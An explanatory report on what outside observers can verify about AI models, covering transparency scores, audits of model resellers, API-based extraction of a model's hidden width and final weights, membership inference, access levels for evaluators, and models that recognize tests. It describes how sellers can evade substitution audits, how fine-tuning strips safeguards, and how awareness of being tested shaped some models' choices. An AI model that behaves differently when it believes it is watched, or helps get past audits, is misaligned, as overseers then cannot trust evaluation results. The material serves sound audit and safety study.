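# What outside observers can verify about AI development and about released AI products

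## What is hidden and what is visible when an AI model is built?

Large AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, take months to build. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do most of that work in private, in their own offices and in data centres that hold many thousands of chips. Until a model is released, outsiders have only what the developer publishes and what they can infer from indirect signs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Developers usually then release the model through an app, a paid interface or a downloadable file, and people outside the company can put questions to it and judge the answers.

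Outsiders differ in what they can see. Ordinary users have the product and its terms of use. Independent researchers examine the same product with more skill and patience, and a few get special access. Regulators can demand documents where the law allows it. Rival companies know the field well enough to interpret small clues, and they recruit from the same pool of engineers. Rival states can also use satellites and spies.

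### The stages, from data to release

Developers first collect data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a regular scorecard of what AI companies disclose, lists the usual sources: public datasets, copies of web pages, licensed archives, writing by paid workers, customers' conversations, and text generated by other models. Website owners can notice crawlers, the programs that copy their pages. Journalists have reported many licensing deals with publishers, but of the 13 companies in the Index, only IBM named its licensed sources.

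Researchers also train many small models to learn which methods are worth trying at full size. Outsiders see almost none of this work, though it can cost as much as the main training run. IBM told the Index team that one of its smaller models, Granite 3 8B, cost about $10 million. Only $2 million of that went to the final pretraining run. The rest went to data processing ($4 million), searches for good training settings ($2 million), and the later training and its experiments ($2 million).

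During pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text by adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Developers track progress by the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data, though he published his own company's curve in the same article.

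Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the developer gives the model tasks and rewards good answers or finished work. Kaplan explains that models learn at this stage to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful, honest assistants. The rewards shape every answer users receive, but users have no way to look them up. Only about half the companies in the Index disclose their training stages and the purpose of each.

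Staff then test the model for abilities and dangers. Some companies also bring in outside evaluators, and five of the 13 companies name the evaluators they contract with. Employees may also start using the model for their own work, which increasingly includes building the next model. Companies can do this internal deployment without announcing it publicly. They have so far deployed some models only internally, and have disclosed a few of these.

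A company can release a model in stages. Google told the Index team that it may test a model internally, then give it to trusted testers, then to a small share of its users, and then widen access further.

| Stage | Users | Independent researchers | Regulators | Rival companies | Rival states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Privacy notices | Crawler visits, published summaries, court papers | Summaries that some laws require | The same public traces, plus contacts with shared data suppliers | Public traces and espionage |
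| Small experiments | Nothing | Published papers | Little or nothing | Papers, rumours, new recruits | Papers and espionage |
| Pretraining | Nothing | Estimates from chips, power and later test scores | What the law obliges developers to file | Better-informed estimates | Satellite images and espionage |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing | Whatever description the developer publishes | What the law obliges developers to file | Guesses from the finished model's behaviour | Guesses and espionage |
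| Internal testing and deployment | Nothing until the launch documents | Direct access for invited evaluators only | Reports that some laws require | Announcements and rumours | Announcements and espionage |
| Release | The model's behaviour | Behaviour over thousands of trials; the weights, if public | Behaviour, plus filings | Everything researchers have | Everything researchers have |

### Verifying, estimating and trusting

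Outsiders' knowledge varies in certainty as well as in amount. Verifying a claim means checking it against evidence that does not depend on the word of whoever made it. Estimating means working out a likely figure, with a margin of error, from indirect evidence. An outsider who can do neither must trust the developer's statement or go without the information.

Outsiders can verify what released AI models can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, regularly measures the capabilities of the leading ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports its latest evaluations of public models. If a developer disputes such results, or a reader doubts them, a third party can get access to the same models and run comparable tests.

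Outside observers usually have to estimate a model's training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The developer knows this number but may not disclose it. Epoch AI, a research group, publishes training compute figures for many models, including estimates for those whose developers give no number.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the loss on text from its own private code. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement because they have neither that text nor the raw pretrained models. The figures may well be right, and OpenAI had reasons to be careful with them, but outsiders have to take the company's word for their accuracy.

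A single estimate can have both visible and hidden parts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity, the measure they used, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Anyone can recheck that arithmetic, but the inputs come from OpenAI, so the estimate can be no more reliable than the figures OpenAI disclosed.

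*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) uses a looser standard, under which a claim is verifiable if it is falsifiable and evidence and arguments can bear on it, even if they cannot make it certain. The paper also lists people who would want to check such claims. A user may want to know that a translation system keeps documents private. A regulator may need to trace the steps that led to a self-driving car's accident. An academic may lack the computers to study large systems. A developer may want to know that its competitors are following good practice. If a competitor cuts corners during development, tests of the finished product may never reveal it.

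*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that developers in a race may be tempted to misstate how well their systems perform or how responsibly they work, and that limits on outside access make this easier. But the paper mainly criticizes verification itself, because cryptographic and statistical checks depend on simplified descriptions of the real situation, and a dishonest company can exploit whatever those descriptions leave out. A check that passes supports only the exact claim it tested, which may be much narrower than the claim people care about.

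### Why release exposes a model and development does not

Once a model is released, its developer cannot choose who questions it, what they ask or how often they rephrase a question and ask again. Thousands of people can compare answers, publish failures and put the same questions to a competitor's model. Their access is usually black-box, meaning that they can only send inputs and read outputs, but this is enough to contradict a false advertisement.

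Developing a model doesn't force a company into contact with outsiders the way releasing one does. Training happens on general-purpose chips that can also run experiments or serve paying customers. From the fence or in a satellite picture, an observer can see a large building with cooling equipment and heavy power lines. These are signs of large-scale computing, but the observer can tell little from them about which job is running. Brundage and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2020 and proposed hardware that could help a company back up claims about how it uses its computers.

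The law fills little of the gap. California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data, but Orr (2026) objects in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that the practices and reasoning behind the data stay hidden. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* on a proposal from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation to make companies reveal how they use AI to build new models. Even where companies have a duty to disclose or have promised to, the public may not benefit. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) finds that voluntary commitments and recent legislation increasingly focus on disclosure that is not public. Regulators may therefore come to know much more than independent researchers.

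Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. A competitor may need only a few weeks to copy a training method that took a year and many failed experiments to find. Details of a developer's computer systems can help thieves steal the model's weights, and a thief with the weights can use the whole model without the limits the developer puts on customers. Training data can contain private information. Some people also argue that if AI is already advancing too fast to control, publishing a shortcut speeds up everyone, including the least careful developers.

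METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could "accelerate other AI developers". The redaction was reasonable if the material would have had that effect, but it left readers unable to examine the main support for METR's conclusions.

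Other motives for secrecy benefit the public less. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that reporting a model's risks may make a company easier to sue. Security does not justify all secrecy either. Eight of the 13 companies in the Index describe how they protect their weights from theft, and according to the Index, companies can do this at the level it asks for with little or no loss of security.

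Secrecy is easiest to defend for weights and methods, because anyone could use them once they were published. The case is weaker for totals, such as the amount of computing used in a training run. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, asks companies to publish that figure for each model. She argues that they already know it and could release it at once, whereas a system for reporting security incidents takes time to set up. Totals are still of some use to rivals. Pachocki concedes that OpenAI's loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, but he published them because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

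### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by a team at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, is the most systematic measure of what AI developers disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model. The latest edition, from December 2025, consists of 100 yes-or-no questions: 34 about the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing; 30 about the model and its release; and 36 about what happens afterwards, including use, monitoring and company policies.

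Wan and colleagues contacted 23 developers. Seven wrote reports on themselves, and the team compiled reports on six more from public material, using an AI agent to help with the search. Two people scored each answer independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then reply, and their corrections and new disclosures raised scores by nearly 10 points on average. A company earns a point when it discloses something specific enough. The scoring does not test whether the disclosure is true, so the Index measures how much information companies give outsiders to trust or check.

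The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66; all three sell mainly to businesses. The best-known developers scored much lower: Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and DeepSeek 32. (One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43, but 46 is consistent with the paper's averages.) Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, these two companies share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks.

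Companies were most secretive about how they build models. On average, they earned 27% of the available points for the resources that go into a model, 46% for the model and its release, and 49% for what comes afterwards. They scored lowest, at 15%, on basic properties of the training data, such as its size and mix of languages. They scored 26% on computing. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing their final training runs used, and the developers whose models probably used the most were among the least open about it.

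How people use a model stays largely hidden even after release, because outsiders can see only their own conversations with it and only the developer can see everyone else's. Information about how people use the models scored only 25%, and information about who uses them, and in which products, scored 29%. No company gave detailed statistics on the amount of use.

The average score was 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Much of the latest fall may come from changes to the test: only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several others stricter. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team approached agreed to submit a report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) puts the share for 2025 at 30%. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, so lower participation also reduced the average. But some companies did stop disclosing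 information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs reported its training compute in 2024, as 6 × 10^23 operations, and gave no figure in 2025.

Wan and colleagues take the wide spread of scores as a sign that secrecy is largely a choice. IBM earned every point for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. That reading is fair up to a point, but a company that spends $10 million on a small model for business customers has less to lose from openness than one competing for the lead. The Index does not measure how much the same openness would hurt OpenAI or Google.

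The scores are also becoming outdated, because they describe models that were current in May 2025, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have since published loss curves. Anthropic has also proposed regularly measuring how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power, and has provided a snapshot of its own figures.

### Cases that do not fit the contrast

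Military and intelligence systems can be in daily use and still be closed to outside testing. The people who encounter them are either operators sworn to secrecy or targets. The public mostly hears about contracts and disputes. In August 2026, for example, a federal judge ruled that the US government had acted illegally when it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, describes the label as retaliation for the company's refusals over lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. The public learned something from the case about the terms on which a developer will supply a military, but a lawsuit of this kind does not show how any fielded system behaves.

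A milder version exists in the civilian market. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI was restricting its cybersecurity model to vetted users. Those users can test it, and everyone else has to rely on what they or OpenAI report. So a model becomes visible to outsiders when independent people are free to probe it and publish what they find, which deployment alone does not guarantee.

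Products can also change after people have tested them, so a test of a hosted model is evidence only about that model on that day. All 13 companies in the Index publish a log of changes, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no system for numbering and retiring versions, so it is hard for customers to be sure which version they are using. Deliberate deception would be even harder to catch. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a provider that passes an audit with one model and then serves its customers another, which the customers would have no way to detect.

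Downloadable weights remove this problem, because a downloaded file does not change. They also let researchers look inside the model and alter it, but they reveal much less about how it was made. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all publish weights, yet each scored only one point out of five for disclosing the properties of its training data, which it earned by stating the amount of data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

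A few developers publish nearly everything. Mozilla cites a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. Outsiders can search published training data for private or copyrighted material. They can also check whether it contains questions from a well-known test, which would inflate the model's score on that test. None of the 13 companies in the Index discloses the overlap between its training data and test questions.

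Even so, full publication does not prove that the published data and code produced the published weights. Aguirre and Millet note that two training runs with identical code and data can produce different weights, and repeating a large run would be very expensive. Retraining therefore could not show that a developer had left a dataset out of the published list. Aguirre and Millet built a prototype that uses a security chip, of a kind most servers already contain, to tie a model's weights to the code and data used to train it. As of July 2024, it worked only for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and no third party had audited it.

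## What can outsiders establish about a released model?

Anyone with an account can prompt a released model and read its answers as often as they can afford. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the particular system they are auditing. Black-box testing doesn't depend on how the model works inside, and it is less likely to leak the developer's secrets than deeper access would be.

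Success in such tests is stronger evidence than failure. If a model repeatedly writes working programs of a certain kind, outsiders can establish that it has this ability without relying on the developer's word. If it fails, the tester may have worded the request badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool the model needed. The model may also have abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) notes that evaluators can sometimes find such abilities by fine-tuning a model, which black-box access does not allow.

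A test that finds no harmful answers only puts an upper limit on how often the model gives them. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n prompts is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A thousand clean trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above roughly 0.3%. A product answering a million similar prompts could still give up to about 3,000 harmful answers a day if it received that many prompts daily. The limit also applies only to prompts like the ones in the test, whereas an attacker looks for prompts that nobody has tried. Casper and colleagues report that black-box methods are unreliable at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers for bad behaviour.

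Careful evaluators word their conclusions to match their evidence. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, using API access (the paid interface that programs use to query a model) and some information from Anthropic. It called the model "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", based mainly on what Anthropic had told it and on strong results in a task about training a small language model quickly. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

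### Is the provider serving the model it names?

Many companies sell access to models that other companies developed. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, for example, and customers who lack the hardware to run them can pay Amazon, Microsoft or a smaller firm to do so. The seller can save money by quantizing the model, which means storing the weights with fewer digits, or by using a smaller model without telling customers. Customers see only the text the model produces, which may look much the same after either change.

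Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the customer's suspicion into a statistical test. The auditor runs Meta's published weights to get reference answers, then sends the same prompts to the seller. A language model normally chooses each token (a word or part of a word) partly by chance, so the answers can differ even if the models are identical. The auditor therefore tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same probability distribution.

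To measure the difference, the auditor compares answers to the same prompt in pairs and counts the positions at which both have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is:

average similarity between two reference answers + average similarity between two seller's answers − 2 × average similarity between a reference answer and a seller's answer

If the seller is running the reference model, its answers resemble the reference answers as closely as the reference answers resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a result chance alone could produce, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random and recalculate, many times over. If the original result is larger than almost all the results from the random splits, that is evidence of a difference.

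Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They gave the models 25 fragments of Wikipedia to continue and collected about 10 answers per fragment. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for quantized or watermarked models. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the extra training was on code and the test prompts were ordinary prose.

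Gao and colleagues then audited commercial services in the summer of 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit. They tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, where an endpoint is one company's version of one model, covering four Llama models. Eleven of the 31 differed from Meta's weights: all four at Perplexity, three of four at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. The test was lenient, counting an endpoint as different only if it failed to match both the full-precision weights and a common half-precision version.

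Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. A failed test does not show the cause, which could be quantization, a watermark, a software error or a different model. At the time, only two of the nine companies disclosed any change that would affect the answers. One of them, Together AI, disclosed quantization and still passed every test. The paper states that Liang co-founded Together AI and that no audited company saw the results before publication. The code and a million sample answers are public, so sceptics can repeat the analysis.

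A seller who expects an audit can defeat this test. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried several methods of detecting substitution against deliberate evasion. When a quantized model supplied 20% of the answers and the genuine model supplied the rest, the equality test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it rarely detected the quantized version even when that version supplied every answer. Gao and colleagues reported a much better result, perhaps because their median also covered cruder quantization and watermarks, which are easier to detect.

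Other black-box methods did no better. Classifiers that are about 98% accurate at identifying which of several different models wrote a text could not tell a model from its quantized version, with accuracy near 50%, the same as guessing. Asking a model to identify itself usually produced the family name but no reliable information about size or precision, and a hidden instruction from the seller could change the name. Quantization also barely changed scores on standard tests. The larger Llama 3 model scored 78.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A seller can also recognize questions from well-known tests and send only those to the genuine model.

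Cai and colleagues found stronger evidence in output probabilities, the likelihoods a model assigns to possible tokens. These can reveal quantization or a small version change, although differences in hardware and software also shift them slightly. The auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison and depends on the seller to return the probabilities, which a dishonest seller can stop doing. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek returned them for the top 20 tokens, while Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock returned none.

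Secure hardware could show customers which model they are using, if sellers adopted it. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a chip, can certify which code and weights it is running. When Cai and colleagues tested one with 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced throughput by less than 3%. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the seller.

Nobody outside the developer has a closed model's weights to run as a reference, but auditors can still check a reseller against the developer's own API. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the equality test to three unofficial resellers. At one of them, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave measurably different answers to mathematics and science questions than the official models did. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest, because the test covers only the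 sampled questions.

Newer audits are designed to show more than whether a swap occurred. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models from 10 families to test whether an auditor can also identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests it answers. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a way to check, without a reference copy, whether a service does less reasoning than the customer pays for. Customers who buy directly from a closed model's developer are less able to verify which model they are using. They can compare today's answers with last month's, but they have no independent evidence that either set came from the model named on the bill.

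### Can outputs reveal a model's size?

For a short time in 2024, outsiders could measure one internal dimension of some closed models exactly. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed how to do this through an ordinary API by exploiting the way a language model produces its output.

At the last step, the model holds its working result as a list of h numbers, where h is called the hidden width. It multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

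scores = W × hidden state

The vocabulary is much larger than the width. One version of Llama, for example, has a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000, which gives the table W 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Every list of scores the model can produce is a weighted sum of those 4,096 columns, so the 32,000 scores cannot vary freely. Similarly, each point on a tilted sheet of paper needs three coordinates, but the points vary in only two independent directions.

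An outsider can count the directions by collecting score lists for many random prompts and stacking them in a matrix. Each new list normally adds a direction until there are h of them. After that, each new list is a combination of earlier ones, so the number of independent lists (the rank of the matrix) stays at h. In practice, rounding errors obscure the rank, so Carlini and colleagues computed the matrix's singular values, which measure how much the lists vary in each direction, and looked for a sudden drop. In Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the drop came almost exactly at that number.

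Commercial APIs did not return full score lists, but some, including OpenAI's, gave probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues gave a large bonus to four tokens at a time, so that these and a fixed reference token made up the top five. They then subtracted the bonus to get each token's score relative to the reference. They rebuilt the full list by repeating this across the vocabulary.

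"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" measured the widths of five OpenAI models with the company's permission. The older ada, babbage and babbage-002 had widths of 1,024, 2,048 and 1,536, and each cost one or two dollars to measure. Measuring two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. For less than $20 in total, the researchers also recovered the whole final table of weights for ada and babbage, up to a mathematical transformation that the outputs cannot determine.

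A model's size depends on its number of layers as well as its width. In a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, the number of weights outside the vocabulary tables is roughly 12 × the number of layers × the width squared. A width of 4,096 gives about 6.4 billion weights with 32 layers and about 12.9 billion with 64. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack past the last layer, so it could not reveal the number of layers. It also did not show how much text the model had learned from, which outsiders would need to know to calculate its training compute, though they can make rough estimates of training compute from test scores.

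OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues showed that a provider can also make a model look wider than it is by adding random dimensions to its last layer, and they disguised a model of width 768 as one of width 1,024. *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes altering the scores slightly so that an attacker can't work out their rank. So even where an API still returns detailed scores, an outsider who measures a model's width cannot be sure that the provider hasn't faked it.

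The changes hindered honest auditors too, because the detailed scores that help a thief learn about a model also help a customer check which model is answering. Cai and colleagues count withholding such information among the ways a provider can evade an audit, and give the response to these attacks as an example. Outsiders cannot tell whether a provider restricts its scores to protect trade secrets or to avoid detection.

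### Can anyone show that a text was in the training data?

Newspapers, authors and picture agencies have sued AI developers for training on their work without permission. Since most developers do not publish their training data, these copyright owners have looked for evidence in the finished models, usually through membership inference. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic task as deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data, using only black-box access to the model. They trained a second model to distinguish the target model's responses to records it was trained on from its responses to new ones. The attack worked against some models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, including ones trained on hospital discharge records.

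The usual clue that a language model trained on a particular text is a low loss on that text, because models tend to predict text they have trained on better than comparable new text. But the loss may also be low because the text is full of clichés or resembles other texts in the training data. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the attacks often mistake close neighbours of training examples for the examples themselves. They imagine an auditor presenting such a result to a judge, and the accused company answering with the method's error rate on similar records.

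*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that an accuser needs to show that the test has a low false-positive rate, meaning that it rarely gives a positive result for a model that did not train on the text. Measuring this rate would require training many models in the same way without the text and counting how often the test still gave a positive result. Outsiders don't know the rest of the training data or the exact method, and could not afford to retrain a large model if they did. Without the false-positive rate, a judge cannot tell how strongly a positive result supports the accusation.

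Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts the model certainly did not train on, such as newspaper articles published after it was finished. Zhang and colleagues object that later articles also mention new people and events, so the model may predict older articles better for that reason alone.

Even perfectly matched comparison texts can give a misleading false-positive rate. The accuser can test many texts on one model, but the false-positive rate is how often one text would be wrongly flagged across many possible models that weren't trained on it. Suppose that, because training is random, half of all models not trained on a certain article would still predict it unusually well, but none would do so for the comparison articles. The comparison would suggest a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate is 50%.

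Choosing texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date reduces the difference in topics, but it limits the method to a narrow period, and the developer may have copied the website they came from a year before the cutoff. Comparing published texts with unpublished drafts can also mislead, even if the drafts could just as easily have been published, because publishing a text changes other texts, and the model may have learned from those. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment in which J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random and might equally have written about Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still predict the published version better, because reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages use the name Harry Potter.

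Membership inference can still be useful despite this argument, because a positive result can justify a closer look or a demand for documents. The argument also does not rule out some methods that produce sound evidence, and Zhang and colleagues describe how they work.

An owner can plant a canary, a random string, in a text before publishing it. For example, the owner might draw the canary from 10,000 equally likely strings, then rank all 10,000 by how well the released model predicts them. If the model never trained on the canary, the canary is no more likely than any other string to rank near the top. If the owner treats a place in the top 100 as evidence of training, the false-positive rate is therefore at most 1%, which the owner can calculate without retraining anything. The canary has to be meaningless and hidden from ordinary readers so that nobody quotes it elsewhere. Watermarks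 in the owner's text work similarly, but use a random pattern of favoured words instead of a single string.

If an owner published a text without canaries or watermarks, the best evidence that a model trained on it is a long, distinctive passage that the model reproduces from a short prompt, since this is very unlikely to happen by chance. Several of the lawsuits rely on such examples. A model can train on a text without memorizing it, so failure to extract a passage does not show that the developer left the text out of the training data.

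API changes have also made these tests harder. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenAI used to report the probability of each token in the user's own prompt, but has removed that option. An owner could have used those probabilities to calculate a model's loss on any article. Without them, even the owner of a well-designed canary may be unable to do the ranking on a closed model.

### What deeper access adds

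These methods are limited by what an API does not expose. Casper and colleagues distinguish several levels of access. The table lists each level and the work it makes possible.

| Level of access | What the evaluator gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests, hand-written attacks, trial-and-error searches for harmful prompts |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as output probabilities | Attacks guided by the probabilities, better checks for substitution |
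| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy its weights | Almost everything white-box access allows, with less risk of theft |
| White-box | The weights and all internal calculations | Attacks computed from the weights, study of the model's internal workings, fine-tuning |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results | Tracing faults to data or methods, choosing better tests |

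An evaluator with the weights can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the answer, and use this to find prompts that produce harmful answers far more efficiently than by guessing. Resistance to these stronger attacks is better evidence of safety than resistance to hand-written ones. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model to test how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Casper and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples removed the safeguards almost entirely. With only black-box access, the evaluator cannot tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from a separate filter that the company could switch off.

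An evaluator who can search the training data can check directly whether it contains a copyright owner's work, and one who has read the developer's own test results knows where to look for weaknesses. White-box access alone doesn't include the training data or the test results, so an evaluator may need access to these as well.

In a 2021 comment on the European Union's draft AI law, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues quote the comment and call the claim unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about what a trained model will do, but that is no reason to withhold weights or training data.

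Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, sort newer techniques by the access they need. Evaluators with partial access to a model's internals can amplify or remove a concept inside the model and watch how its answers change, or look for traces of a backdoor. Tlaie and Farrell object that current evaluation mostly amounts to "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That criticism applies to any test whose result depends on the model's own account of itself, but not to tests that give a model a task and watch what it does.

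Deeper access also creates risks for the developer. Tlaie and Farrell warn that thieves or foreign governments could attack a remote evaluation to steal the model. They would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises. They considered this unfeasible in early 2025, but some companies have since let outsiders in. Casper and colleagues say an auditor's report should state what access the auditor had. A reader who sees only that a model "passed an external audit" cannot tell whether anyone examined its internal workings.

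### Models that recognize tests or change after them

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says the results of black-box audits are guaranteed to reflect how a system would behave in practice. That is true only if the system behaves the same way when it appears to be under test as it does in use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's pre-release tests, several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that leading models have become better at recognizing tests as their general abilities have grown, and gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as a clear example.

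A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic has tried to measure how often noticing does change behaviour, using interpretability tools to look for signs of test awareness inside the model and links between those signs and what the model did. According to cheema, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. In the same post, cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. The audit results would overstate the model's safety in ordinary use if it behaved better because it noticed the test, and understate it if it behaved worse because it took the danger to be fictional.

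Outsiders could not have produced the 43% figure, because it required access to the model's internals. With black-box access, they can make tests more realistic or compare answers to obvious tests with answers to disguised ones. They may also be able to read some of the model's reasoning, but that reasoning may not show that the model has recognized a test.

The model may also change between the test and its use. METR's conclusions about Mythos 5.2 date from September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release, and describe a snapshot that METR elsewhere calls "Model 3 Early". After release, Gao and colleagues' equality test can detect some changes. An auditor can save the model's answers on the day of a safety test and later compare them with new answers to the same prompts. If the two sets differ clearly, the model or the software running it has probably changed, and the auditor should repeat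 the safety test. If they match, the model may still have changed in ways those prompts do not reveal.

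## How much can outsiders infer about training from chips, power and test scores?

Outsiders can question a released model but not a training run, so they try to estimate the run's size from any traces left by its use of chips, electricity and time. The usual measure of size is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Much of the argument is about whether particular runs used more or less than 10^26 FLOP.

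### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the group's database of AI models, describes three methods. One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a real run achieves. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, so large runs typically reach only 30–50%. In 2020, OpenAI wrote that its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, or the work one Nvidia V100 chip does in 2,500 days. Epoch assumed a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 operations a second and a utilisation of 30%. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate of training compute is 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

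Another method counts the arithmetic that the model needed:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are roughly the model's weights. When a model predicts a token, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition. Calculating how to correct the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six per weight per token. If the model goes through the data several times, the formula counts the tokens each time. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula includes only those active weights.

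The shortcut works well for ordinary language models. Epoch counted the operations for the original 2017 transformer layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10^18 FLOP. The shortcut gives 6.8 × 10^18, based on the 7.5 billion tokens the model processed and its roughly 151 million weights used in arithmetic (another 62 million are in look-up tables). Epoch prefers counting operations to working from hardware when it has the numbers, because it doesn't have to guess the utilisation.

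Companies with closed models often publish neither set of numbers. Epoch then estimates training compute from test scores instead. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute it knows. It finds the compute at which each curve reaches the closed model's score, and takes the median as its estimate.

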